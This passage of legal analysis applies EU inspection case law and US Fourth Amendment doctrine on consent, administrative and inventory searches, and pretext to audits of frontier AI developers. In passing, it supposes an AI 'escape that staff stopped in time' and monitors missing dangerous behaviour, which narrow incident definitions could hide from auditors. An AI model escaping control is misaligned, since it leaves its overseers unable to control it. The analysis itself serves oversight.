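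In Dow Benelux (1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered an inspection of a chemical company that the Commission suspected of joining plastics cartels. The company argued that the Commission had improperly based its suspicion on information from an earlier investigation. The Court dismissed the challenge but explained how the Commission may and may not use such information.

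The Commission may not use what it obtains in an inspection for a purpose other than the one stated in the decision. The Court reasoned that this purpose limitation protects business secrets and the company's right to defend itself, which would mean little if the Commission could state one suspicion and then rely on evidence of another. If the Commission happens to find signs of a different offence, however, it may open a new investigation to check or complete the information. It can use the document it found as a lead, but it has to obtain its evidence again under a decision that names the new subject.

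The following example is an inference about how the rule might apply to a model evaluation. The Commission gets access to a model to test its hacking ability, and its experts find thousands of pirated books while searching the training data for the source of that ability. The Commission could not fine the developer over copyright on the basis of those files, but it could send a new request for information about the company's copyright policy and use the reply. The developer would learn of the new suspicion and have a chance to answer it, but could still be fined.

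The analogy is imperfect because competition law expressly allows the Commission to use information only for the purpose for which it acquired it, while the AI Act appears to have no equally plain rule for evaluations. Article 78(2) limits what authorities may request and requires them to delete data they no longer need for the purpose for which they obtained it. The implementing regulation's express limit on reuse covers documents obtained through access to the Commission's file, so it mainly restrains the accused developer and its advisers. A developer objecting to the Commission's reuse of information would therefore have to rely on the right of defence, which applies throughout EU law and was half of the Court's reasoning in Dow Benelux.

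### Inspectors briefed on another matter: Deutsche Bahn

Because officials are allowed to follow up a chance discovery, they could be tempted to inspect a company on one ground, look for evidence on another, and describe whatever they find as an accident. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar case in Deutsche Bahn (C-583/13 P, 2015).

In March 2011, the Commission inspected the German railway group over suspicions that it gave its own train companies unfair discounts on electricity. Before the inspection, the Commission had told its officials about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary that ran freight terminals, but the inspection decision did not mention the terminals. The officials found documents about the terminals, and the Commission adopted a second decision covering them while the officials were still on the premises. It adopted a third decision in July.

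The lower EU court upheld all three inspections, but the Court of Justice annulled the second and third decisions. It accepted that inspectors need background information, but held that this must relate to the subject of the inspection. The Commission could not treat the documents as a chance find because the officials already knew about the terminals complaint. It had deprived the railway of its right to know what the inspection was about by leaving the complaint out of the first decision. The Court rejected the railway's other main argument, that the Commission should have obtained a judge's permission beforehand.

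The Court looked at what the officials had been told, what the decision said, and what they took, without having to establish what any official secretly wanted. American law generally gives less weight to an officer's hidden motive if the search was otherwise justified. The European approach is easier on the company in one respect, because the company can use a briefing note to prove what officials knew and does not have to prove why they acted.

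This suggests that the Commission should be careful about what it tells the experts who evaluate a model. The AI Office receives incident reports, complaints from companies that build on a model, and messages from whistleblowers. An official preparing a test of hacking ability may well know about a complaint that the same developer hides defects from its customers. If the official mentions the complaint to the experts and they then collect records about those defects, the developer could argue that the evidence was collected unlawfully. The Commission could avoid this by naming both subjects in its decision, provided Article 92 allows an evaluation of each, but the developer would then know what the Commission was looking for and could prepare.

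A court might be less strict here than in Deutsche Bahn, because a remote test of a model does not intrude on premises protected by EU law, as an office inspection does. Little would fall outside a stated purpose as broad as "to investigate systemic risks", so a developer would do better to challenge the decision as too vague than to argue that the experts exceeded it.

The order to disable logging would make either argument harder to prove. In a competition inspection, the company's lawyers can accompany the officials and see which documents they copy. A developer whose logs are off may not know what an evaluator opened, and would probably find out only if the Commission later relied on the material. The developer might never learn that officials had used information as background or passed it to colleagues working on another case.

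EU courts can also annul a decision for "misuse of powers", which means using a power mainly for a purpose other than the one for which the law granted it. This is the closest European equivalent of a rule against pretext. Nothing suggests that the Commission would use an evaluation to help European companies copy a competitor, but an American developer might suspect it because Virkkunen has said that Europe's most important task is to speed up the creation of its own AI models so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones. The courts would require objective evidence, and the most useful evidence would be a record of which files the evaluators had opened.

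## Consent and compelled inspection in United States law

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but it binds only the government. METR, Apollo Research and Accenture's Faculty are private organisations that work with AI companies by invitation, so they ordinarily can't violate it. If one of them copied a file against the terms of its contract, the developer could sue for breach. If an auditor read an employee's private messages, the employee might be able to sue for invasion of privacy.

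American courts have spent decades deciding what people agree to when they let an official search their property, and what the official may do if they refuse. Audit contracts raise similar questions but have very little case law of their own. The constitutional rules from these court decisions would also apply directly if a state inspected developers itself, and possibly if it required a private firm to do so.

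### Private auditors under official rules

The leading case on private searchers, Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), concerned federal rules on testing railway workers for alcohol and drugs. Slobogin (2023), in *“Volunteer” Searches*, explains that the rules required tests after major accidents and let the railways decide whether to test after lesser accidents or breaches of safety rules such as speeding. The railways were private companies, but the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing, forbidden the railways to bargain the power away, and given itself a right to the results. The Court upheld the whole programme as reasonable, even without warrants or suspicion of a particular worker. A private searcher who counts as a government agent must therefore respect constitutional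 limits, but the search may still be lawful.

Kosseff (2021), in *Online Service Providers and the Fight Against Child Exploitation*, complains that Skinner gives lower courts little guidance on how much official encouragement makes a private searcher a government agent. Many of them ask whether the government knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government. In United States v. Keith (2013), a federal court in Massachusetts considered similar factors. The internet company AOL had automatically scanned a customer's email for images of child abuse and sent a match to a non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The court found that AOL was not a government agent, because it scanned email for its own business reasons and no law required it to. It found that the Center was a government agent, because Congress funded and authorised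 its work and it opened the files solely to help prosecutors.

The Illinois law requires an annual audit of large developers, and an auditor under it would fall somewhere between the two. The audit is compulsory, which goes further than the optional tests in Skinner, and the state receives a redacted copy of the report. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons*, a search is not private if regulations make it mandatory, as with checks of carry-on bags at airports. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and makes the first decision about which records to hand over, and no official directs the work. The arrangement resembles the audit of a listed company's accounts, which American law has required since the 1930s, and courts do not generally treat those accountants as government agents.

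The auditor would therefore probably count as a private actor, at least in a dispute with the developer. The developer might still challenge the statute itself, because the state orders the developer to open its records. Skinner is a closer precedent for an engineer whose messages the auditor reads than for the developer, because the workers, not the railways, objected to the tests in that case.

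Scholars disagree about how broadly to define a government agent. Slobogin assumes that the government acts whenever it compels a third party to hand over information. Under that view, the engineer can at least argue that the audit is government action, because the law compels the employer to open its records. Kosseff would ask only whether the government exercised "substantial control" over the search, judged by what officials did. Under this test, an Illinois auditor appears to be a private actor. Gray (2024), in *Is Google a State Agent*, argues that the Fourth Amendment should apply to powerful private companies that watch the public. That argument applies more to a developer that searches its users' conversations than to an outsider who audits the developer.

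Kosseff's test seems the most workable for audits. Many evaluators entered the field because they worry about the dangers a state audit law addresses, so asking whether they meant to serve the state or themselves would seldom produce a clear answer.

Some proposals to make auditors more independent of developers would tie them more closely to the government. If Illinois picked the auditor, paid it from public funds, set the questions and took the full report, the auditor would look much more like the Center in Keith than like AOL. The Fourth Amendment would then probably apply, and a judge could exclude the auditor's findings from a criminal trial if the search was unreasonable. If the auditor is private, prosecutors can generally use what it found and passed on, provided they do not search further without a warrant. A developer might therefore have more constitutional protection against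 an auditor the state appointed than against one it hired itself.

### Pledges made under pressure

A search by consent needs neither a warrant nor any suspicion, so courts examine closely whether the person really agreed. In Schneckloth v. Bustamonte (1973), a California police officer stopped a car for a broken headlight and asked a passenger, whose brother owned the car, if he could search it. The passenger agreed, and the police found stolen cheques under a seat. The Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary and that a judge decides this from all the circumstances, such as the person's age and education and the length of the questioning. The police did not have to prove that the passenger knew he could refuse. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that people can't meaningfully give up a right they don't know they have.

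In Bumper v. North Carolina (1968), four white officers went to the isolated home of Hattie Leath, a 66-year-old Black widow, to look for evidence against her grandson. One of them told her he had a search warrant, and she let them in. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of a warrant. The Court rejected this and held that yielding to a claim of legal authority is not consent, because an officer who claims to have a warrant in effect tells the occupant that she has no right to resist.

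In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A court applying the search cases would almost certainly find that they signed voluntarily. The pledge could be seen as made under pressure, because the president who asked for it leads a government that buys AI services and controls exports of advanced chips. Under Schneckloth, that influence would be one circumstance among many. The signatories are large companies with experienced lawyers, the Accord is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed outside evaluation earlier that month.

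Under the reasoning in Bumper, a developer has not consented if it opens its records because an official claimed a power that did not exist. Suppose an Illinois official tells a developer in 2027 that state law already requires it to admit an auditor, although the duty begins only in January 2028. If the developer opens its records because of that statement, it has not consented. Much voluntary regulation begins instead with a warning that the legislature will pass a tougher law unless companies cooperate. A developer given that warning faces an unpleasant choice, but the legislature is entitled to pass such a law.

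The Accord also leaves open what the companies agreed to. A promise to work with some auditor is closer to a promise to consent later, because it does not authorise a particular person to read particular files. The developer then gives its actual consent in each contract. Under the Fourth Amendment, people can generally withdraw consent during a search. A developer that withdraws from an audit may breach its contract and may have to explain itself to the public, but a short contract with a right to terminate leaves it nearly as free to withdraw as a driver who has consented to a car search.

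Marshall's objection has little force for a company with a legal department, but it has more for the company's staff. A junior engineer whose manager asks her to speak to an evaluator may not know whether she can decline, or what happens if she does. It would be easy to state in the invitation that interviews are optional, although some witnesses could then decline to speak to the auditor.

### What a yes covers

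Florida v. Jimeno (1991) is the main case on the scope of consent. A police officer stopped Enio Jimeno's car, told him that he suspected there were drugs in it, and received permission to search. The officer opened a folded paper bag on the floor and found cocaine. Jimeno argued that his consent to a search of the car did not cover the bag. The Supreme Court judged the scope of his consent by what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the exchange. Since the officer had said he was looking for drugs, and people keep drugs in containers, a reasonable person would have understood the permission to include the bag. The Court suggested that permission to search a car's trunk would probably not cover breaking open a locked briefcase inside it.

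Under the test, the scope of a search depends on its stated object, not on what either side privately meant. In OpenAI's dispute with Apollo Research over whether the assessment was limited to one training run, the test favours Apollo on the general point, because a reasonable reader of the published claims would have expected more than one run. But the agreement reportedly limits Apollo to specific models and periods, and a clear limit overrides what a reader would otherwise assume.

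Jimeno would not have entitled Apollo to more records, however. The case determines when a searcher has exceeded consent, but it does not require anyone to allow the full search they agreed to, and they may narrow their consent at any time. An auditor who receives too little has to rely on contract law or publicity.

Dissenting in Jimeno, Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Stevens, thought that an officer who wants to open a closed container should ask again. The majority saw no reason to require this of the police. Auditors have plenty of time to ask during a three-month audit, and a written request for each new category of records would show what the company had agreed to before anyone opened them.

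### Consent for employees' messages

Although a company owns its chat system, its staff wrote the messages in it. In United States v. Matlock (1974), the Supreme Court held that a woman who shared a bedroom with a suspect could consent to a search of it because they both used the room. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to workplaces. In United States v. Ziegler (2007), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that an employee could expect some privacy in his locked office. It held that his employer could still consent to a search of his work computer because the company owned and monitored the machine and had told staff that it did.

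By analogy, a developer can probably consent to an audit of messages on its work accounts, especially if its written policy warns that it may read them. The case is weaker if the company promised its staff privacy, or if the messages are in a personal email account that somebody opened on a work laptop. Owning the laptop does not make the employer the owner of the account, and Kosseff notes that an American appeals court has held that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails they store with a commercial provider.

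Some searches are unwise even when a company has legal authority to consent to them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether engineers had warned about a faulty monitor. The company could give the auditor two years of everyone's private chats, or it could search the safety team's work channels for mentions of the monitor's name in the three months before the fault appeared. The narrower search would expose far fewer messages about illness and pay, but it would miss a warning that used other words, so the auditor should be able to ask for a wider search and explain why. Telling staff in advance which channels an auditor may read would let them discuss personal matters elsewhere, but they might also move awkward warnings out of those channels.

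Customers have an interest too, because a developer's monitoring records can include their conversations. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a suspect's location records from his phone company. People do not automatically lose their privacy by using a service that keeps records. Slobogin goes further, arguing that the Fourth Amendment should apply when a company willingly gives the government its customers' data, partly because the company betrays a duty to those customers. That argument does not cover disclosure to a private auditor, but it would apply if officials joined the audit team and the company voluntarily showed them customers' chats.

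### Neutral standards instead of suspicion

If the owner refuses consent, an official normally needs a warrant. In a criminal investigation, a judge will issue one only on probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. That standard would prevent most safety inspections, because they are meant to find faults that nobody has noticed yet.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a tenant for insisting on a warrant before a housing inspection. City inspectors had tried three times to get his permission to inspect the ground-floor rooms he leased, and the city prosecuted him for refusing. The Court also made this kind of warrant much easier to get. Inspectors do not need to suspect a particular home, and a judge can approve the inspection if it follows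 reasonable standards for the area as a whole, such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, the Court extended the rule to commercial premises in a case where the owner of a locked warehouse had turned away a fire inspector.

Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc. (1978) applied the rule to federal workplace safety inspections. An inspector told the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process and that nobody had complained about it. The owner refused the inspection. The Court required a warrant, but said the agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral sources.

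For AI, neutral standards could be quite simple. A state agency might inspect every developer above a computing threshold once a year, drawing ten training runs at random from each company's list and examining their monitoring logs. The agency would not have to show that a company had done anything wrong. The rule would also stop an official from singling out a developer because its chief executive had criticised the governor. An inspector could depart from the plan because of a whistleblower's tip, but would then have to show a judge the specific evidence.

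Random selection can miss serious problems. If only one of a company's 200 training runs went badly wrong, a random draw of ten has a 5% chance of including it. An experienced evaluator who could choose freely might do much better by starting with the largest run or the one engineers complained about. A plan can allow for this by always including the largest runs, provided this rule is stated in advance. Inspectors would still give up some discretion in exchange for evidence that they did not pick the company for a bad reason.

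The Court in Camara also considered housing inspections a relatively limited intrusion because they are impersonal and not aimed at finding evidence of crime. A test of a model's hacking ability fits that description fairly well. Searching staff messages is more personal, and an audit is less clearly separate from law enforcement if its report goes to an attorney general who can sue. A court might therefore want tighter standards for searching messages than for testing the model.

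### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

Inspectors can inspect businesses without a warrant in a few industries that the law calls closely regulated. The Supreme Court reasons that anyone who enters such a business knows that officials will inspect it. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard whose owner, Joseph Burger, dismantled cars and sold the parts. He had neither the licence nor the stock records that the law required. The officers checked the numbers on several vehicles and parts and found that some were stolen.

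The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling the owner that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

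These conditions apply only once a court has decided that an industry is closely regulated. The Supreme Court had recognised four such industries by 2015: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Lower courts still have trouble applying the category. The Tenth Circuit (2024), another federal appeals court, sent the question back to the trial court in a case about a Kansas kennel. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the factors, including the history of warrantless inspections, the extent of the rules, similar rules elsewhere and the danger the business poses. The table applies them to frontier AI.

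| Factor | For close regulation | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Illinois makes developers plan for incidents that could kill or injure more than 50 people | Most everyday uses of the models are harmless |
| Extent of the rules | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and annual audits | No licence, and developers write most of their own safety rules |
| History of inspection | A new industry can qualify | Officials have no tradition of inspecting developers |
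| Similar rules elsewhere | California and New York regulate frontier developers too | Neither requires an audit |

The AI industry's newness is not a serious obstacle to warrantless inspection. In Burger, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier warning that it would be absurd if officials could never inspect a dangerous new industry without a warrant, and gave nuclear power as the example. The comparison helps a state only up to a point, because nuclear operators need a licence and must follow detailed technical rules, while Illinois requires neither of AI developers.

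Whether the rules are extensive enough is a harder question, and the precedents support different answers. The junkyard law required little more than registration, a fee, a record of stock and inspections. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that New York regulated many ordinary trades as strictly. He also said that a state can't use its inspections to prove that an industry is regulated closely enough to justify them. The Illinois law might well be extensive enough under the majority's view, but Brennan's reasoning would exclude the annual audit, leaving mostly duties to write, publish and report.

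The Court moved closer to Brennan's position in 2015, when it refused to add hotels to the list. Los Angeles hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but the Court said such rules apply to a great many businesses. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, read the decision as apparently restricting the whole exception. The Court also stressed that hotels are not intrinsically dangerous. That reasoning would help a state that wanted to inspect AI developers, because the developers' own safety frameworks describe how their models could cause a catastrophe.

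Under the laws in force or due by 2028, frontier AI probably isn't a closely regulated industry. A state that licensed developers and set technical standards for securing weights or testing models would have a much better argument that it is. New York would face a further obstacle, because its highest court rejected the closely regulated industry exception under the state's own constitution in 1992.

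Even if frontier AI qualified as a closely regulated industry, a law allowing warrantless inspections would have to meet the conditions in Burger. The state's interest in preventing mass casualties is clearly substantial. Whether warrantless inspections are necessary would depend on what the inspectors want to see. Surprise was essential in Burger because stolen car parts pass through a junkyard quickly. An AI company's staff could delete a log in seconds, but a law that required tamper-evident logs would reduce the need for surprise. The case for an unannounced visit is stronger when inspectors are checking whether a company is hiding a model from its auditors.

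Limiting the inspectors' discretion may be the most difficult condition to meet. New York's officers could visit only during business hours and inspect only records and the vehicles or parts that the record-keeping rules covered. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at their third level of assurance to have authority to examine any system, process or decision. A company can agree to that in a contract, but a law that gave state inspectors the same authority without a warrant would probably fail unless it listed the records and systems they could open.

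Little legal scholarship on AI deals with inspections of developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* covers police access to chatbot conversations and automated licence plate readers. Hans's *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (2018) is more relevant. It examines regulators' demands for data from companies such as Uber and Airbnb, and questions whether inspection powers designed for premises should cover records about a company's customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, a case brought by a ride-hailing company, makes a related argument on behalf of business that a search must be connected to the government's interest. If courts required that connection, a state inspecting for catastrophic risk could examine tests of a model's knowledge of weapons, but would struggle to justify copying ordinary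 users' chats.

Another pending dispute could affect continuous monitoring, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for their higher levels of assurance. Maine requires lobster fishers to carry GPS trackers on their boats. In April 2026, Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked the Supreme Court in *Thompson v. Wilson* to consider whether this round-the-clock tracking is an unreasonable search. A ruling for the fishers could make it harder for a state to demand a continuous feed of a developer's monitoring data, even if the state could lawfully inspect the same records once a year.

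### Review before compliance

The hotel case also set out what an owner can expect outside the closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), motel operators challenged a city ordinance that made them show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this requirement by five votes to four, holding that an owner must have a chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Without that chance, the Court said, the police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding anything wrong, and the owner could still refuse the next search only at the risk of arrest. The Court also worried that officers might use the inspections as a pretext for harassment.

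The procedure can be quick. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause. Most owners comply. An owner who objects can ask a judge or an administrative law judge to cancel the subpoena. If the officer reasonably suspects tampering, the officer can guard the register until the hearing. For a surprise inspection, the officer can ask a judge for a warrant without telling the owner. Justice Antonin Scalia thought these steps were unnecessary for a brief look at a guest register, and doubted that they would work in a city with some 2,000 hotels. There are far fewer frontier developers, so his doubt about practicality would carry much less weight for them.

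The Illinois law probably meets this requirement already, if the requirement applies at all. Nobody can arrest a developer for refusing a request, and the attorney general has to sue before a court can impose a penalty. The law's weakness is that the judge would rule on whether the records were "reasonably necessary" in the same case that decides the penalty, perhaps a year after the audit ended. A developer with a sincere objection has to guess the outcome, and the auditor has to finish the report without the records.

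An early hearing would help both the auditor and the developer. Suppose an auditor asks for internal messages about a safety committee's approval of a model and receives only the minutes. Under a review procedure, the auditor would put the request in writing, and the developer would have perhaps ten days to produce the messages or object. An administrative law judge could read them privately and order the developer to hand over those that mention the model's early use. Meanwhile, the developer would have to preserve everything. It would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. The developer would gain protection against broad, speculative requests, and the auditor would gain a binding order, which Illinois does not now provide.

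The main drawback of allowing these objections is delay. In Patel, the Court expected few objections because most businesses consent to inspections, but an AI company with valuable secrets and a large legal team might object to nearly everything. Five month-long disputes, heard one after another, would use up most of a six-month audit. The legislature could limit the delay by setting short deadlines and requiring all objections to be heard together. It could also make a developer that loses a frivolous objection pay the auditor's costs.

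Whether a closely regulated company would get such a hearing is still open to argument. *Burger* allowed inspections without one. The Liberty Justice Center's *Thompson v. Wilson* brief, which supports the lobster fishers, argues that the exception for closely regulated industries does not rule out review beforehand. A state could avoid the dispute by offering the hearing to every developer, and it would lose little because it could still ask a judge for a warrant when it needed to inspect without notice.

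A hearing is useful only if somebody asks for it. The Los Angeles police wanted to see the register, so they had good reason to pursue a refusal, but an Illinois auditor who hopes to be hired again may not. The law could let the attorney general request a ruling instead, but the attorney general would need to know that the developer had refused something, so the law would also have to require auditors to report each refusal when it happens.

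## Inventory searches: can standard criteria serve a hidden aim?

A neutral inspection plan and an early hearing limit what an inspector can look at, but neither reveals why the inspector wants to look. American courts have dealt with this problem most directly in cases about inventory searches. When the police impound a car, they usually list what is in it. They need no warrant or suspicion if they follow a standard procedure, and prosecutors can use any drugs that turn up. An officer who suspects a driver of dealing therefore has a reason to call a search for drugs an inventory.

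### Opperman: the glove compartment

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *South Dakota v. Opperman* (1976), police in Vermillion had ticketed a car twice in one morning for illegal parking and towed it to the city's impound lot, an old highway yard with a makeshift fence. An officer saw a watch on the dashboard and other belongings in the back, had the door unlocked, and inventoried the contents using a standard form. He found a bag of marijuana in the unlocked glove compartment.

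The Court held, by five votes to four, that the search was reasonable. It said the purpose of an inventory is to protect the owner's belongings and to protect the police from claims of theft and from dangerous objects. Probable cause is a standard for criminal investigations, so the Court did not require it for routine caretaking. It also saw no sign that the procedure was a pretext for an investigation.

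Justice Lewis Powell explained in a concurrence why the police didn't need a warrant to inventory an impounded car. A warrant puts a judge between the citizen and an officer eager to find evidence. In an inventory the judge would have nothing to decide, because the police treat every impounded car alike and the officer usually can't choose which car to search or how far to go. The Vermillion police had not searched the trunk because it was locked. Powell added that they had found a chequebook and a loan book, but nothing suggested they had examined the contents. Auditors can rarely show the same restraint, because they have to read a record to learn anything from it.

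### Bertine: the backpack

In Colorado v. Bertine (1987), police in Boulder arrested Steven Bertine for drunk driving, and a second officer inventoried his van before the tow truck came. The officer opened a closed backpack, a nylon bag inside it and metal canisters inside that bag, and found cocaine, other drugs and $700. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the state could use this evidence. The trial judge had found that the department's procedures required officers to open containers and list the contents, and that the officers had acted in good faith. The Court reasoned that officers with little time need a single familiar standard, so they should not have to weigh the owner's privacy against the possible danger for each bag.

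Bertine also argued that the officers had too much choice before the search, because they could either impound a van, which led to a full inventory, or lock it in a public car park, which did not. The Court replied that police may use discretion if they follow standard criteria and act on something other than a suspicion that they will find evidence of a crime. It thought Boulder had such criteria. For instance, officers could not leave a vehicle where there was a reasonable risk of vandalism, or without the driver's approval.

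Justice Marshall, whose dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court Justice Brennan joined, thought these criteria did not limit officers in practice. The officer who searched the van had testified that the choice not to park and lock it was his "own individual discretionary decision". The police had stopped Bertine beside ample public parking. The arresting officer said that what an inventory covered would vary from officer to officer, depending on what made them suspicious. Although the criteria included the driver's approval, nobody told Bertine that the van could be parked and locked, and he testified that he would have agreed to it.

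The inventory was also poor. The officer did not record Bertine's credit cards, a hydraulic jack or tyre chains, left $150 from Bertine's wallet out of the relevant section of the form, and kept his house keys for two days. A list with these gaps would hardly have protected the police against a claim of theft.

Marshall argued that a court should reject a search made without established procedures even if nobody can prove bad faith, because unlimited discretion creates a grave danger of abuse. The majority also required standard procedures, so the disagreement was about whether Boulder had any. Marshall had the better evidence on the decision to impound. Conditions in a police directive limit discretion only if officers apply them, and an officer who never asks for the driver's approval can always report that he didn't have it.

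### Wells: the locked suitcase

In 1985, a Florida state trooper stopped Martin Wells for speeding, arrested him for drunk driving and impounded his car. During the inventory, the trooper found two marijuana cigarette butts in the ashtray and a locked suitcase in the trunk. On his instructions, staff at the impound facility forced the suitcase open and found a large amount of marijuana in a garbage bag.

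In *Florida v. Wells* (1990), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the state could not use marijuana found in a suitcase during an inventory search. The Florida Highway Patrol had no policy on opening closed containers, so the trooper alone decided whether to open the suitcase. The Court held that an inventory must not become a "ruse for a general rummaging" for evidence, and that a policy should be designed to produce an inventory. Florida argued that a manual it adopted after the search wrote down existing practice, but the prosecution had offered no evidence of that practice when Wells first challenged the search.

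Brennan's concurrence described how the trooper used this freedom. The trooper's superior had left it to him whether to impound the car. He had seen a lot of cash on its floor, and he told the man helping him that the money came from a drug deal and that he wanted to search the car thoroughly. They started at 1:30 in the morning and spent ten minutes prying at the suitcase lock with two knives. The trooper asked nobody whether he should open the suitcase, and testified that he "had to take [his] chances."

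The justices disagreed about how much choice a policy could leave to officers. Florida's highest court had required police to open either every container or none. The majority in Wells thought this too rigid and would let officers open containers whose contents they couldn't identify from the outside. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted rules between the extremes, such as opening everything unlocked or everything above a certain size, but did not want individual officers to decide. Brennan also objected, and pointed out that the Court did not need to settle this question to decide the case.

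At oral argument in *Florida v. Martin Leslie Wells* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1989), the state's lawyer claimed that officers must open every container. When a justice asked whether that included a bottle of Coca-Cola or a bottle of 1873 wine, the lawyer narrowed the claim to containers that one can't see into. The majority later approved a rule close to this one.

That rule is workable because other people can check whether a suitcase is opaque, which they can't do with an officer's feeling about it. An audit could similarly require the auditor to open any incident record whose summary doesn't identify the model involved. Letting the auditor open any record that "appears significant" would be much closer to having no rule.

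### When a court asks about motive

American courts do not consider an officer's private motives when judging most searches and arrests. In the Supreme Court case *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes vice officers in Washington became suspicious when a truck waited more than 20 seconds at a stop sign. The truck then turned without signalling and sped off. The officers stopped it, supposedly to warn the driver about his driving, and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands.

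The defendants argued that traffic rules are so detailed that almost every driver breaks one, which lets the police stop anyone they like. They wanted courts to ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the stated reason. Their evidence was fairly good, since local police regulations allowed plainclothes officers in unmarked cars to enforce traffic laws only when a violation immediately threatened someone's safety. The Court unanimously rejected the argument, holding that the stop was reasonable whatever the officers' motive because they had probable cause to believe that the driver had broken traffic laws.

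But the Court treated inventory searches and administrative inspections, such as the junkyard visit in Burger, as exceptions. Police don't need probable cause for these searches because of the purposes they serve, so a search made for some other purpose isn't exempt. This distinction is sensible because probable cause requires evidence about a particular person, which limits whom an officer can pick. Without that requirement, only the purpose and procedure of the search limit the officer's choice.

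The U.S. Supreme Court's *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) shows that following a procedure exactly may not be enough to make a stop lawful. Indianapolis set up six roadblocks to look for drugs. Officers stopped a predetermined number of cars, had to treat each the same way, and could not pick a car out of sequence. A police dog sniffed around every car. In about four months, officers stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, 55 of them for drug crimes.

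The Court struck down the programme six to three because its primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. It had earlier approved roadblocks to catch drunk drivers and, near the Mexican border, illegal immigrants. It would not let Indianapolis rely on a secondary purpose such as checking licences, because a city could then justify almost any roadblock by having officers ask for a licence too. The Court said that judges should examine the programme's purpose, not individual officers' motives.

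Standard criteria can serve an improper aim even if the people applying them have no discretion. Indianapolis made the aim easy to prove because its signs told drivers they were approaching a narcotics checkpoint. If the signs had announced a licence check, a judge would have had to infer the purpose from the checkpoint's design, including the dog at every stop and the police's use of crime statistics to choose locations.

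### How an officer can follow every rule for another reason

In Arkansas v. Sullivan (2001), police arrested a driver for traffic violations and carrying a weapon, then found drugs in an inventory search of his vehicle. The Arkansas courts excluded the drugs because they considered the arrest a pretext for the search. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because, under Whren, an officer's motive does not invalidate an arrest made with probable cause.

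An officer who wants to look inside a particular car can take advantage of this. He follows the car until the driver commits an offence that allows an arrest, arrests the driver, and has the car towed. Department policy then requires an inventory of everything in it. The officer chooses whom to arrest, and a court will not ask about his motive for that choice. His motive can matter at the inventory, but by then he is only doing what the policy requires.

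Judges look for outward signs of a hidden purpose. They check whether the police had a policy before the search, and the lack of one was the problem in Wells. They also check whether the police made an inventory. Florida's lawyer told the justices that an inventory list for Wells's car existed, but the state had never put it in evidence. Where officers search can also reveal their purpose. The same lawyer conceded that an officer who looked inside a car's air manifold would show another motive, because nobody keeps valuables there.

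Judges can also compare how officials treated one person with how they treat others. In Whren, the Court recalled an immigration arrest that a suspect had called a cover for an FBI search. The lower courts had found that officials treated him exactly as they would have treated someone the FBI was not investigating. The Court accepted that following regular procedure is some evidence against pretext, but said that departing from it does not prove pretext.

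These signs mostly expose careless officers. An officer who has a written policy, completes the form and tells nobody about his suspicions will probably have his search upheld. In Bertine, the Court found no evidence that the police had acted in bad faith or for the "sole purpose" of investigation, wording that seems to leave room for mixed motives. An officer who wanted to protect the owner's property and also hoped to find drugs might pass that test.

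### Where an aim can hide in an audit

An official, an auditor or the developer may have a hidden aim, which can influence how the audit criteria are written, who is audited and when, or which records are selected.

Suppose a state requires every developer to show auditors all records that mention a particular training method. The rule is the same for everyone and leaves the auditor no choice. But if only one company uses that method, and a rival suggested the rule, its effect is to open that company's secrets to outsiders. Checking whether the auditor applied the rule correctly would not reveal this. As in Edmond, one has to ask whether the rule's stated purpose explains its design. If the audit is meant to test whether monitors catch dangerous behaviour, the auditor needs records of what the monitors missed, whichever training method was involved.

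Developers can also abuse standard criteria, by writing them to keep problems out of the auditor's view. The Illinois law lets a developer write most of the framework that the auditor checks. If a developer defined an "incident" as an event that harmed someone outside the company, an auditor could read every incident record and learn nothing about an escape that staff stopped in time. Publishing draft criteria with a reason for each would help against both kinds of abuse, because competitors and researchers could point out a rule that affects only one company or a definition that leaves out the worst cases.

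Choosing whom to audit is like choosing whether to impound Bertine's van. Boulder's strict rule on containers applied only after an officer had decided to impound. If a law allowed an audit after any breach of a long list of reporting duties, an official could probably find a late form at every developer, much as the defendants in Whren said of traffic offences. The official could then audit the one bidding against a favoured company for a government contract. Illinois largely avoids such selective audits by requiring an annual audit of every large developer. The European Commission has more freedom because it can choose which of the most capable models to investigate for systemic risks.

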